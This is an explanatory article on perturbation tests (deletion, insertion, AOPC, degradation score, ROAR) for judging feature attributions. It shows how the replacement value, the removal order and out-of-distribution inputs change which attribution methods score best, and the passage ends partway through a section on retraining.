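# How perturbation tests of feature attributions vary with their settings and with the output class

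## How perturbation tests score a feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each feature of an input a score for how much it contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a text or successive sensor readings. People use attributions when they need to know why a model made a particular prediction. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) mention clinicians who want to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and US lenders, who must by law give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal.

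For such purposes the attribution has to be correct, meaning that it reflects what the model relies on. Researchers also call this property faithfulness or fidelity. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the formulas behind these terms and found papers using one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Researchers often measure correctness with a perturbation test, in which a tester alters features in order of their scores and records how the model's output changes.

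### Attributions and the missing correct answer

A classifier takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and returns a probability for each of several classes. Given a heart recording, it might return .95 for "abnormal" and .05 for "normal". In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define the goal of an attribution method as finding the contribution $R_i$ of each feature $x_i$ to one chosen output $S_c$, the model's score for class $c$. A positive $R_i$ means the feature raised that score, and a negative $R_i$ means it lowered the score. Plotting the contributions in the shape of the input gives a heatmap.

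Normally nobody knows the right contributions, and human judgement is a poor substitute. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that a classifier may have learned to detect cows by the grass around them. Comparing its attribution with a hand-drawn box around the cow would then penalise the attribution for correctly highlighting the grass. Absent features can matter too. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the example of a handwritten 3, which differs from an 8 in the strokes missing on its left side, so a correct heatmap may highlight blank paper.

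Nor do the methods agree among themselves. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical order. The following methods recur in the experiments on perturbation tests:

- Gradients: the partial derivative $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, or how fast the output changes when the feature changes very slightly. With the sign dropped, the result is a saliency map.
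- Gradient times input: the same derivative multiplied by the feature's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$.
- Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017): the average gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, often all zeros, to $x$, multiplied by $x_i - x_i'$. The scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$.
- SmoothGrad: the average of the gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added.
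- SHAP variants: estimates of the Shapley value from game theory. One switches the features from reference values to their actual values one at a time, notes the change each switch brings, and averages over all possible orders. KernelSHAP estimates this by a weighted linear regression on masked inputs, Gradient SHAP by averaging gradients over several reference inputs.
- Occlusion: the drop in output when a fixed value replaces one feature or patch, $S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i=0]})$.

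The gradient and gradient times input can rank features differently even for a trivial model. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks higher. For someone with 1,000 in the first and 10 in the second, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 100, so the first ranks higher. Both calculations are correct. With a deep network, a user cannot see from the formula why the rankings disagree, and needs some outside check.

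### The test step by step

Samek and colleagues introduced the perturbation test for images, generalising an earlier procedure for binary pixels. In outline it runs as follows.

1. Compute the attribution for the class to be explained and rank the features by score.
2. Overwrite the few highest-ranked features with a replacement value, such as zero, a mean, noise or a blurred version of the original.
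3. Run the altered input through the unchanged model and record its output for the same class, even if the model now prefers another.
4. Overwrite the next few features, leaving the earlier ones overwritten, and record again. Continue up to a chosen share of the input.
5. Plot the recorded outputs against the share altered. This is the perturbation curve. Reduce it to one number and average over many inputs.

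Samek and colleagues called this order "most relevant first", or MoRF. A tester can also start from the bottom of the ranking, an order called "least relevant first", or LeRF. If the attribution is good, the MoRF curve should fall early and the LeRF curve should stay high for a long time.

The original experiments used 5,040 images from each of three collections. At each step the researchers overwrote a region of 9 by 9 pixels with uniform random noise, stopping after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. For comparison, they also overwrote regions in random order. On one of the collections, rankings by gradient size did worse than the random order, which showed that a plausible method can fail the test.

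They summarised each curve by the area over it, the AOPC. Write $f$ for the model's output for the explained class, $x^{(0)}$ for the original input and $x^{(k)}$ for the input after $k$ MoRF steps. Then, averaged over all inputs,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[ f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right]$$

where $L$ is the number of steps. Higher is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues measured the area under the curve instead and called the score deletion. They paired it with insertion, which starts from an emptied input and restores the top-ranked features first. In the averaged form that Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, use for deletion, the two are

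$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(k)}), \qquad \mathrm{Insertion} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(\tilde{x}^{(k)})$$

where $\tilde{x}^{(k)}$ keeps only the features from the top $k$ steps and has replacement values everywhere else. A low deletion score and a high insertion score count as good. Both remain in everyday use. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts deletion from insertion to get a single figure, and *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) adapts the pair to a model that has no classes at all, comparing the attribution's order with a random one.

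The degradation score, DS, combines the two removal orders. It goes back to *Restricting the Flow* (2020), which takes the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. The argument there is that the MoRF curve alone favours any ranking that disrupts the network quickly, and networks are so sensitive to small changes that the disruptive spots need not hold meaningful information. The LeRF curve favours rankings that keep back enough of the input for the classification to survive. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, write the score for $m$ steps as

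$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left( \mathrm{LeRF}_i - \mathrm{MoRF}_i \right)$$

with $\mathrm{LeRF}_i$ and $\mathrm{MoRF}_i$ the class probabilities after step $i$. It runs from -1 to 1. Zero means that the order made no difference, and a negative value that the features at the bottom of the ranking mattered more than those at the top.

Suppose the model gives the heart recording a probability of .95 for "abnormal", and the tester takes four steps in each direction.

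| Step | LeRF | MoRF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .95 | .70 | .25 |
| 2 | .90 | .40 | .50 |
| 3 | .85 | .25 | .60 |
| 4 | .80 | .15 | .65 |

The differences add up to 2.00, and dividing by four gives DS = .50. The same MoRF column gives a deletion score of .375 and an AOPC of .46. An attribution with the reverse ranking would have a DS of -.50.

Some of these scores are closely related. DS is the average of the LeRF column minus the deletion score, here .875 - .375. As Gevaert and colleagues note, keeping the top $k$ features is the same as removing all the others, so if the test runs through the entire input with one replacement value, the insertion curve is the LeRF curve read backwards. Insertion minus deletion then equals DS except for a small difference at the end points. This does not hold for Petsiuk and colleagues' insertion and deletion scores, because they replaced deleted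 pixels with a constant colour but inserted pixels into a blurred copy of the image.

*Restricting the Flow* reports DS values for ResNet-50, a standard image network, with tiles of 8 by 8 pixels. Random scores got 0.000, signed gradients 0.002, saliency maps 0.287, Integrated Gradients 0.401, SmoothGrad 0.485 and the best method 0.573. These values are not directly comparable with a DS computed from raw probabilities, because the probabilities were first rescaled so that 1 is the model's average performance on intact images and 0 is its average output on fully degraded ones.

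### The assumption behind the scores

These tests assume, as Baer and colleagues state, that altering important features should degrade the prediction in proportion to their attributed importance, and that altering irrelevant features should have minimal effect. The four scores above use only part of this assumption, because they take only the order of the features from the attribution. Doubling the highest attribution therefore doesn't change them. Ancona and colleagues' Sensitivity-n also uses the sizes of the attributions. It removes random sets of $n$ features and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the removed features' attributions.

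The assumption can fail even when the attribution is right. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) objects that perturbation tests require a unique set of important features, which may not exist. For example, a heart recording may contain two irregular beats, either of which is enough for the model to output "abnormal". Erasing one barely changes the probability of that output, although the model responds to both. Restoring one to an emptied recording brings the probability back up.

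Deletion and insertion can therefore disagree without either being in error. Shanklin and colleagues class AOPC as a measure of dependence (whether the output falls without the top features) and insertion as a measure of retained support (whether the top features are enough). For two closely related measures, which remove or keep a single selected set of features, they prove that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They argue that a general demand for faithfulness is incomplete, because an attribution does not come labeled as a claim about dependence or about retained support. That seems right for the scores defined here, so any claim that one attribution is "more faithful" needs to include the score used.

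The output must also change because the original feature is gone, not because of what the tester put in its place. This became pressing when Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, extended the test from images to time series, where a zero can itself indicate an anomaly. They added replacements that reverse or average a short stretch of the series, and compared the model's loss of accuracy with the loss from altering the same number of randomly chosen points.

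### Reliance, class differences and usefulness

A perturbation test measures whether the model relies on the highlighted features, not whether those features distinguish the classes in the data or whether the explanation helps a person.

Gevaert and colleagues distinguish model-centric attribution, which identifies the features a model relies on, from data-centric attribution, which identifies the features that carry information about the class. A model often needs only some of the informative features to predict well, so a correct model-centric attribution will give low scores to the ones it doesn't use, even if a cardiologist would find them informative. An overfitted model may rely on features that carry no general information, and a correct model-centric attribution has to score those highly.

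In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested directly whether heatmaps help people predict an image classifier's output. The 1,150 online participants studied the classifier's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its output on new images without heatmaps. In a task where the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, participants trained with occlusion maps scored 1.22 times as high as those trained without explanations. On a pair of fox species that the classifier often confused, none of the six methods helped. Deletion scores predicted these results poorly, and in the two tasks where heatmaps did help, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Six methods per task are too few to establish a trade-off between correctness and usefulness, but the results show that a good deletion score does not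 guarantee that a method is useful.

More encouragingly, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports a perturbation score whose ranking of methods correlates much better with people's preferences than the rankings from existing scores do. But preference is a weaker criterion than prediction, because someone can like an explanation and still be no better at predicting what the model will do. Colin and colleagues designed their experiment around prediction for this reason.

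### What the tester has to choose

The formulas do not specify six settings: the replacement value, the number of features altered per step, the removal order, the total share of the input altered, the output quantity recorded, and how the results are summarized. Four published set-ups show how much these choices vary.

| Setting | Samek and colleagues | Schlegel and colleagues | *Restricting the Flow* | Baer and colleagues |
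|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | uniform random noise | zero, inverted values, reversed stretch, local mean | a constant | six strategies, plus constants from -2 to 2 |
| Group size | 9×9 pixels | single points or short stretches | 8×8 or 14×14 pixels | 2% of the series |
| Order | MoRF | top-ranked points, all at once | MoRF and LeRF | MoRF and LeRF |
| Extent | 15.7% of the image | points above a threshold, such as the 90th percentile | whole image | 50% of the series |
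| Output recorded | score for the predicted class | accuracy on the test set | rescaled class probability | probability of the predicted class |
| Summary | AOPC | accuracy loss, set against random points | area between the curves | DS |

Other combinations are also used. Gevaert and colleagues, for example, record logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. The attribution does not specify the replacement value, group size, order or extent, which together determine the altered inputs the model receives. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on the replacement value, and Baer and colleagues found that the same test can give systematically different scores to different classes.

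## The replacement value and which method it favours

A linear model with two features is enough to show that the replacement value can decide which attribution gets the better score. Let the model be $f(x) = w \cdot x$. Overwriting feature $i$ with the value $c$ turns its share of the output from $w_i x_i$ into $w_i c$, so the output drops by

$$\Delta_i = w_i\,(x_i - c)$$

The weight $w_i$ comes from the model and $x_i$ from the input, but the tester picks $c$. With $w = (2, 1)$ and $x = (0.5, 2)$, the model outputs 3.

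| Replacement value | Drop from feature 1 | Drop from feature 2 | Remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 0$ | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | feature 2 |
| $c = -1$ | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | either |
| $c = -2$ | 2 × 2.5 = 5 | 1 × 4 = 4 | feature 1 |

Between the first row and the last the correct order reverses, although the model and the input are the same throughout.

For this input, the gradient is (2, 1) and ranks feature 1 first, while gradient times input is (1, 2) and ranks feature 2 first. With $c = 0$, removing features in the gradient's order gives outputs of 2 and then 0, for a deletion score of 1. The other order gives 1 and then 0, for a score of 0.5. Lower is better, so gradient times input scores better. With $c = -2$, the gradient scores better, because its order gives -2 and then -6, for a score of -4, while the other order gives -1 and then -6, for a score of -3.5.

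If $c$ lies far below every feature value, those values hardly matter and the best order goes from the largest weight to the smallest. If $c$ lies far above them, overwriting a feature with a positive weight raises the output, and the best order starts with the smallest weight. No single order is best for every $c$ if the weights differ.

Replacing a feature by a value such as 0 or -2 measures exactly what the feature adds compared with that value. Either choice is valid, but the score then depends on the tester's choice as well as on the model. Some attribution methods also have a comparison value built in. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients with the reference input $x'$ gives feature $i$ the attribution $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, which equals $\Delta_i$ when the reference equals the replacement. A researcher who uses the same value for both therefore guarantees the method the best possible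 deletion score.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) reports a similar effect in real image networks. It compares several reference inputs for Integrated Gradients on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, removing top-ranked pixels by either setting them to a mean or blurring them. References drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did better than most others. A blurred reference did as well as these when the test also removed pixels by blurring.

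Using the same value for the reference and the replacement also hides errors. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if black pixels make up part of the object, as in a killer whale. A test that replaces pixels with black leaves those pixels unchanged, so it cannot detect the error. The same article gives the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a reading of 0, a zero reference attributes none of the predicted danger to the reading. A zero replacement would leave the prediction unchanged and so appear to confirm that the reading didn't matter.

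### Two propositions about linear models

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues extend the argument to any number of features. Their first proposition concerns replacement by zero, which lowers a linear model's output by $w_i x_i$ when feature $i$ is replaced. A drop at the first step also lowers the output at every later step, so the deletion score is lowest when the largest drops come first. Any method that ranks features by $w_i x_i$ is therefore optimal.

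Gradient times input does this by definition, and so do occlusion with zeros and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference. The fourth optimal method is RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' own attribution method. It runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the input and scores each feature by the average output when that feature stays visible. For a linear model, this average is a constant plus half of $w_i x_i$, so the ranking is the same.

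In the second proposition, the tester adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to the selected features. Picard and colleagues state that Saliency (here the gradient with its sign kept) and SmoothGrad are then optimal. Both methods return the weights $w_i$ when the model is linear.

As stated, the proposition has the wrong sign. The noise averages 0.5, and adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. In the two-feature example, the average increase is 1 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2. Perturbing the features in the gradient's order gives average outputs of 4 and 4.5, for a deletion score of 4.25. The opposite order gives 3.5 and 4.5, for a better (lower) score of 4. The deletion score is lowest when the smallest weights come first, which is the reverse of Saliency's ranking. The proof sorts the weights as if the noise lowered the output. The proposition would be true with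 noise between -1 and 0, and every order would do equally well on average with noise that averages zero.

Even after the correction, one ranking cannot in general be optimal for both added noise and zero replacement. Under added noise, the feature's own value cancels out, so the best order depends only on the weights, while under zero replacement it depends on the products $w_i x_i$.

The propositions don't predict which method should do better in the experiments, though, because the uniform-noise replacement there overwrites pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. For a linear model, the average drop would then be $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$, the same as with a mid-grey replacement. Neither Saliency nor gradient times input generally ranks features by this quantity.

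### Black pixels and white pixels

The role of the sign is easy to see in trained networks when pixels are replaced with plain black or white. Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, split the usual saliency map into two. The positive map keeps the pixels that would raise the predicted class's score if brighter, and the negative map keeps those that would raise it if darker. They then overwrote the top-ranked pixels and recorded how often the network kept its original prediction. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where a lower value means the prediction changed sooner. CIFAR-10 and Imagenette each contain photographs in ten classes.

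| Network and data | Black, ordinary map | Black, positive map | White, ordinary map | White, negative map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | .23 | .14 | .21 | .14 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | .23 | .11 | .22 | .12 |
| Small convolutional network, Imagenette | .24 | .12 | .21 | .11 |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | .26 | .14 | .23 | .18 |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, Imagenette | .28 | .21 | .26 | .20 |
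| Pretrained ConvNeXt, Imagenette | .49 | .37 | .46 | .37 |

The positive map beats the ordinary one on all six networks when the replacement value is black, and the negative map does when it is white, although the two maps highlight pixels for opposite reasons. The linear formula predicts this pattern. Black is the minimum brightness, so $x_i - c$ is never negative and only positive weights produce a drop. With white, the maximum, $x_i - c$ is never positive, so only negative weights do.

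The ordinary map, which ignores the sign, scores almost the same with black as with white, so testing that map alone could suggest that the colour doesn't matter. Llorente and colleagues tabulate areas only for the pairings that should work, positive maps with black and negative maps with white, so these numbers don't show how much worse a map scores with the wrong colour.

### Eleven replacement values on ImageNet

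Picard and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger networks. They used ResNet50 and a Vision Transformer, or ViT, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Both classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The researchers ran over 15 attribution methods and tested them with 11 replacement values:

- random noise, uniform or normal;
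- a single colour, which could be zero, a random colour, the mean colour of the data set, the mean colour of the image, or the median colour of the data set;
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area;
- a scrambled version of the image's frequency content, in which either the strengths or the positions of the waves that make up the image are mixed up.

The researchers tested more than 20,000 explanations, about 14,000 on ResNet50 and 6,000 on the ViT, where they used nine of the replacement types. On both networks, the deletion ranking changed so much with the replacement value that they warn someone could choose a value to favour a particular method. They also found the combined LeRF and MoRF score unstable.

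In other experiments, the ranking of methods varied less with the replacement value. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* reports insertion minus deletion scores for three methods on a ConvNeXt network, using three replacement values. One of the methods, Ra-NEM, is a network trained to produce feature rankings that do well on such scores.

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | .429 | .466 | .261 |
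| RISE | .266 | .267 | .198 |
| Integrated Gradients | .138 | .191 | .160 |

The scores change considerably with the replacement value, but the ranking of the three methods stays the same. A ranking is more likely to hold when the methods are this far apart, however, and Ra-NEM's training used all three replacements. The gap between RISE and Integrated Gradients also shrinks from .128 with noise to .038 with blur, so a fourth method scoring between them could easily have changed places with one of them.

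*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports a different effect in explanations of a transformer's classifications of 116 breast MRI samples as no lesion, benign or malignant. The experiment removed patches in four ways. Two replaced them with extreme black and white values outside the range of the scans, and one used the lowest intensity in each image. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's computation, so it needs no replacement value. The table shows the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for three of the paper's attribution methods and a random order. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM weight the network's internal features by gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across layers with gradients.

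| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .355 | .409 | .476 | .512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | .346 | .342 | .327 | .336 |
| Grad-CAM | .347 | .332 | .323 | .336 |
| HiResCAM | .358 | .383 | .388 | .417 |

In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the replacement affects the ranking of methods much less than it affects whether the test can distinguish a method from chance. They conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement, but Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the top two places with all four replacements, with overlapping confidence intervals, and HiResCAM is always last among the attribution methods. Grad-CAM's advantage over a random order varies more. It is .176 with attention masking, .153 with the lowest intensity, .077 with white and only .008 with black, so a tester who used only black would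 have concluded that none of the methods worked.

The researchers suspect that the extreme values produce images too unlike the training data. That probably explains part of the result, but white is as extreme as black and still separated the methods to some degree. The result also comes from a single task and a classifier that was only moderately accurate (.57).

In *BEE*, Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2025) built attributions from five kinds of reference input and counted how often each kind produced the best-scoring attribution on ResNet101. Normal noise did so 41% of the time on insertion but only 19% on deletion, where uniform noise did so 51% of the time. The two usual scores thus favour attributions built from different reference inputs.

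Yet when they replaced the standard black masking in their tests with other values, the comparison between methods showed the same trends. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because their own method generates several candidate attributions for each image and keeps the one that scores best on the test being run. It should therefore stay ahead under any replacement value for which it repeats that selection.

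Together, the experiments suggest that large gaps between methods often remain when the replacement value changes, but small ones often do not. A comparison of more than 15 methods probably contains many small gaps, which may be why Picard and colleagues saw their results change so much.

### Why insertion rankings look steadier

On ResNet50, the insertion ranking was much more stable than the deletion ranking. In the linear model, the order that is best for deletion is also best for insertion with the same replacement value, so the two rankings should change together. The difference must therefore come from how the network responds to the images in the two tests.

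Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each intermediate image was by the distance from the network's internal representation of it to the nearest representation of a training image. They also marked the steps over which 80% of the area under each curve accumulates. The images in those steps were mostly out-of-distribution for insertion, which starts from an emptied image, but mostly close to the training data for deletion.

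Their explanation is that insertion gives the best score to whichever attribution gets the network out of the unfamiliar range in the fewest steps. If so, the ranking could be stable because it measures this ability under every replacement value, even if that ability has little to do with how the network classified the original photograph. The insertion ranking was less stable on the ViT, so the stability may not extend to other architectures.

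The 80% figure is stronger evidence against insertion than for deletion. A deletion curve starts high because the photograph is still nearly intact, so for almost any attribution much of the area lies in the early steps. Two methods could have the same area over those steps and differ only in the later ones, where the images are less familiar. The share of the area that comes from familiar images therefore doesn't show where the difference between two methods arises. Picard and colleagues say only that deletion could be reliable if the replacement removed information precisely enough.

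### Removing information and staying familiar

A good replacement should remove the information in the pixels it covers and leave an image that still resembles what the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues measured the first by the average size of the network's logits as the replacement spread over the image, taking lower logits to mean that less information was left. They measured the second, again, by the distance to the nearest training image.

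None of the existing replacements did well at both lowering the logits and keeping the images close to the training data. Those that lowered the logits most also moved the images furthest from the training data, while those that changed the images less left recognisable content behind. ResNet50 often assigned high confidence to some class even when the image was made entirely of replacement values.

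The conflict arises because a fill that blends in with an image has to take something from that image, which may be the information the tester wanted to remove. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports a milder version of this problem in a comparison of eight ways of colouring over segments of a photograph. Filling each segment with its own mean colour hid less from the classifier than covering all segments with a single colour, whichever colour that was. The problem was worse with smaller segments, because their colour is more uniform and their mean is therefore closer to the original pixels.

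Inpainting fills a gap with plausible content generated from the rest of the picture. The result looks natural, but it can give a correct attribution a bad score. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. A correct attribution ranks the snow first, but when the tester removes some of it, the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow, so the output barely falls. If an incorrect attribution ranks the dog first, the model replaces the dog with snow, which gives the classifier more of the feature it relies on.

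Picard and colleagues also show two attributions with little in common, one with randomly scattered pixels and one with a structured selection, for which inpainting reconstructs nearly the same image. The two attributions would therefore get nearly the same deletion score, which would depend as much on what the inpainting model can reconstruct as on what the classifier uses.

Despite these examples, inpainting can still work when the evidence is a small lesion surrounded by healthy tissue, because a model that fills the gap with healthy tissue removes exactly that evidence. But the tester has to know in advance that the classifier uses the lesion and not its surroundings, which is usually what the attribution was supposed to reveal. Picard and colleagues conclude that a replacement should not depend on the image being tested, though they leave open whether better generative models could change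 this. Another option is to retrain the classifier on altered images, but this changes the model being tested.

### A replacement image for each model

They propose computing a replacement image from the network itself. An image that looks empty to a person, such as a grey square, can still activate a network, so they search for one that activates the network's last internal layer as little as possible.

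The search adapts a technique for feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network. Ordinary feature visualisation tends to produce high-frequency patterns that don't look like photographs. To avoid this, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, treated the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). They fixed the magnitudes at their average over natural images and searched only over the phases.

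Picard and colleagues keep that constraint but reverse the goal. Let $r$ be the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ the phases, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ the operation that turns waves back into an image, and $f_\ell$ the network up to its penultimate layer. The search is for

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\lVert f_\ell\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

If the minimum is zero, the final layer receives only zeros and outputs only its bias terms. The tester computes the image once per network and uses it for every photograph. The images for nine ImageNet networks looked very different, which supports the view that no single image is neutral for all models. In the experiments, this replacement removed information more efficiently than existing replacements and stayed closer to the training data.

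The search is a weak point because the problem is non-convex. An optimiser can settle in a local minimum that is not the best one, and runs with different starting phases may produce different images. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the best solution. This seems manageable in practice, since a tester can measure how much activation is left, repeat the search from several starting points, and check whether the ranking of attribution methods stays the same.

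It is harder to know whether the network processes the image as it would a natural one. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that networks process feature visualisations along largely different internal paths from natural images. They studied images that maximise activations, so the result may not apply to an image that minimises them. Still, it shows that an image can have natural-looking frequencies and produce the desired activation in one layer without the rest of the network processing it like a natural image.

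Very low activations may also indicate that an input is unfamiliar. *T2FNorm* (2023) reports that out-of-distribution inputs typically produce smaller activations in the penultimate layer than familiar ones. The detector in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) classifies an input as out-of-distribution when its activations, measured in a suitable part of the network, fall below a threshold. An image with activations of zero is the extreme case of such an input.

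Picard and colleagues argue the opposite, that the distance from a zero representation to the nearest training image can't be larger than the smallest activation among the training images. This is true by the definition of distance. Low logits likewise follow from sending zeros to the last layer. Good results on both measures are therefore partly built in when the whole image is replaced. The measurements give little evidence about whether the replacement makes the ranking of attribution methods more accurate. Testing that would require a comparison with attributions known to be right.

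Computing the replacement from the model removes an arbitrary choice by the tester, but the result still favours some methods over others. The linear model, for example, has no hidden layers, so its final layer receives the input itself, and the image with zero activation is $x = 0$ (leaving aside the constraint on magnitudes). The procedure would therefore choose $c = 0$, under which gradient times input is optimal and the plain gradient generally is not. The procedure also gives each network a different replacement, which makes it harder to compare scores between networks.

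Finally, the network receives the complete replacement image only at the end of deletion or the start of insertion. At every other step, the input is part photograph and part replacement. The search makes activations small for the complete replacement image, but because the network is nonlinear, combining part of that image with part of a photograph can still produce edges and textures that activate the network.

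## Altered inputs the model has never seen

A perturbation curve looks the same whether it falls because the altered input has lost information that the model needs or because the input is so unlike the training data that the model's output is unreliable.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and a ResNet-50's test accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the class information, and the first network lost about 63 of the 76 points because it had not been trained on such images.

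Milder damage can have the same effect. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* shows that random masks can change a classifier's prediction even when most of the image is still visible. It also reports that existing perturbation tests often distinguish poorly between real attributions and randomly generated maps.

The unfamiliarity of altered inputs can change the ranking of attribution methods because it may lower some methods' curves more than others. One method may remove thousands of scattered pixels and another a single compact patch, and a network can respond very differently to the two. The remedies below are meant to keep this effect out of the score.

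### Retraining on the altered data

Hooker and colleagues' own remedy is to retrain the network on the altered inputs, a method they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image, using the original network.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
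4. Record its accuracy on the altered test images. Average over five training runs, and repeat for other shares of removed pixels.

Low accuracy counts as good because it means the attribution identified pixels whose information the new network could not recover from the other pixels. The test requires a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered data sets from three photo collections and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700.

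The table gives some of their ImageNet accuracies in percent. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of noisy gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. The Sobel filter only detects edges and does not use the network.

| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
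|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Sobel filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backprop | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

The three basic methods did worse than a random order, except at 10%, where Guided Backprop did slightly better. The two squared or variance-based methods did far better than anything else.

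The sign of the scores explains part of the gap. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) objects that the comparison mixes signed and unsigned attributions. A signed ranking removes the pixels that raised the class score and leaves those that lowered it, and a new network can still learn from the remaining pixels. The paper also finds that the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and retrains, separates methods well once the signs are treated consistently, although Hooker and colleagues had dismissed it as a weak discriminator. But the sign cannot explain the whole gap. When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic attributions without averaging, they did only slightly better than the random order and came nowhere near 11%.

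The shape of the removed region probably matters more. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels that were more spread out. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. A retrained network still reached 61.95% accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed in a scattered pattern, but only 5.33% when the removed pixels formed one rectangle. The scattered pixels that remain give a rough picture of the entire bird, while the thin border left around a rectangle does not. The rectangle therefore gets an excellent ROAR score, even though neither selection was based on a model.

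Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a similar operation that spreads local maxima did so in 74. This is slightly weaker evidence against ROAR than it looks, because averaging neighbouring scores can also cancel noise and so improve a poor estimate of importance. Noise cancellation cannot explain the result for the random rectangle.

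### Whether the new network is still the one to explain

If an attribution is correct for the classifier that recognises huskies only by the snow, ROAR removes the snow from every photograph. The new network learns to recognise the dog instead, so accuracy stays high and the correct attribution gets a bad score.

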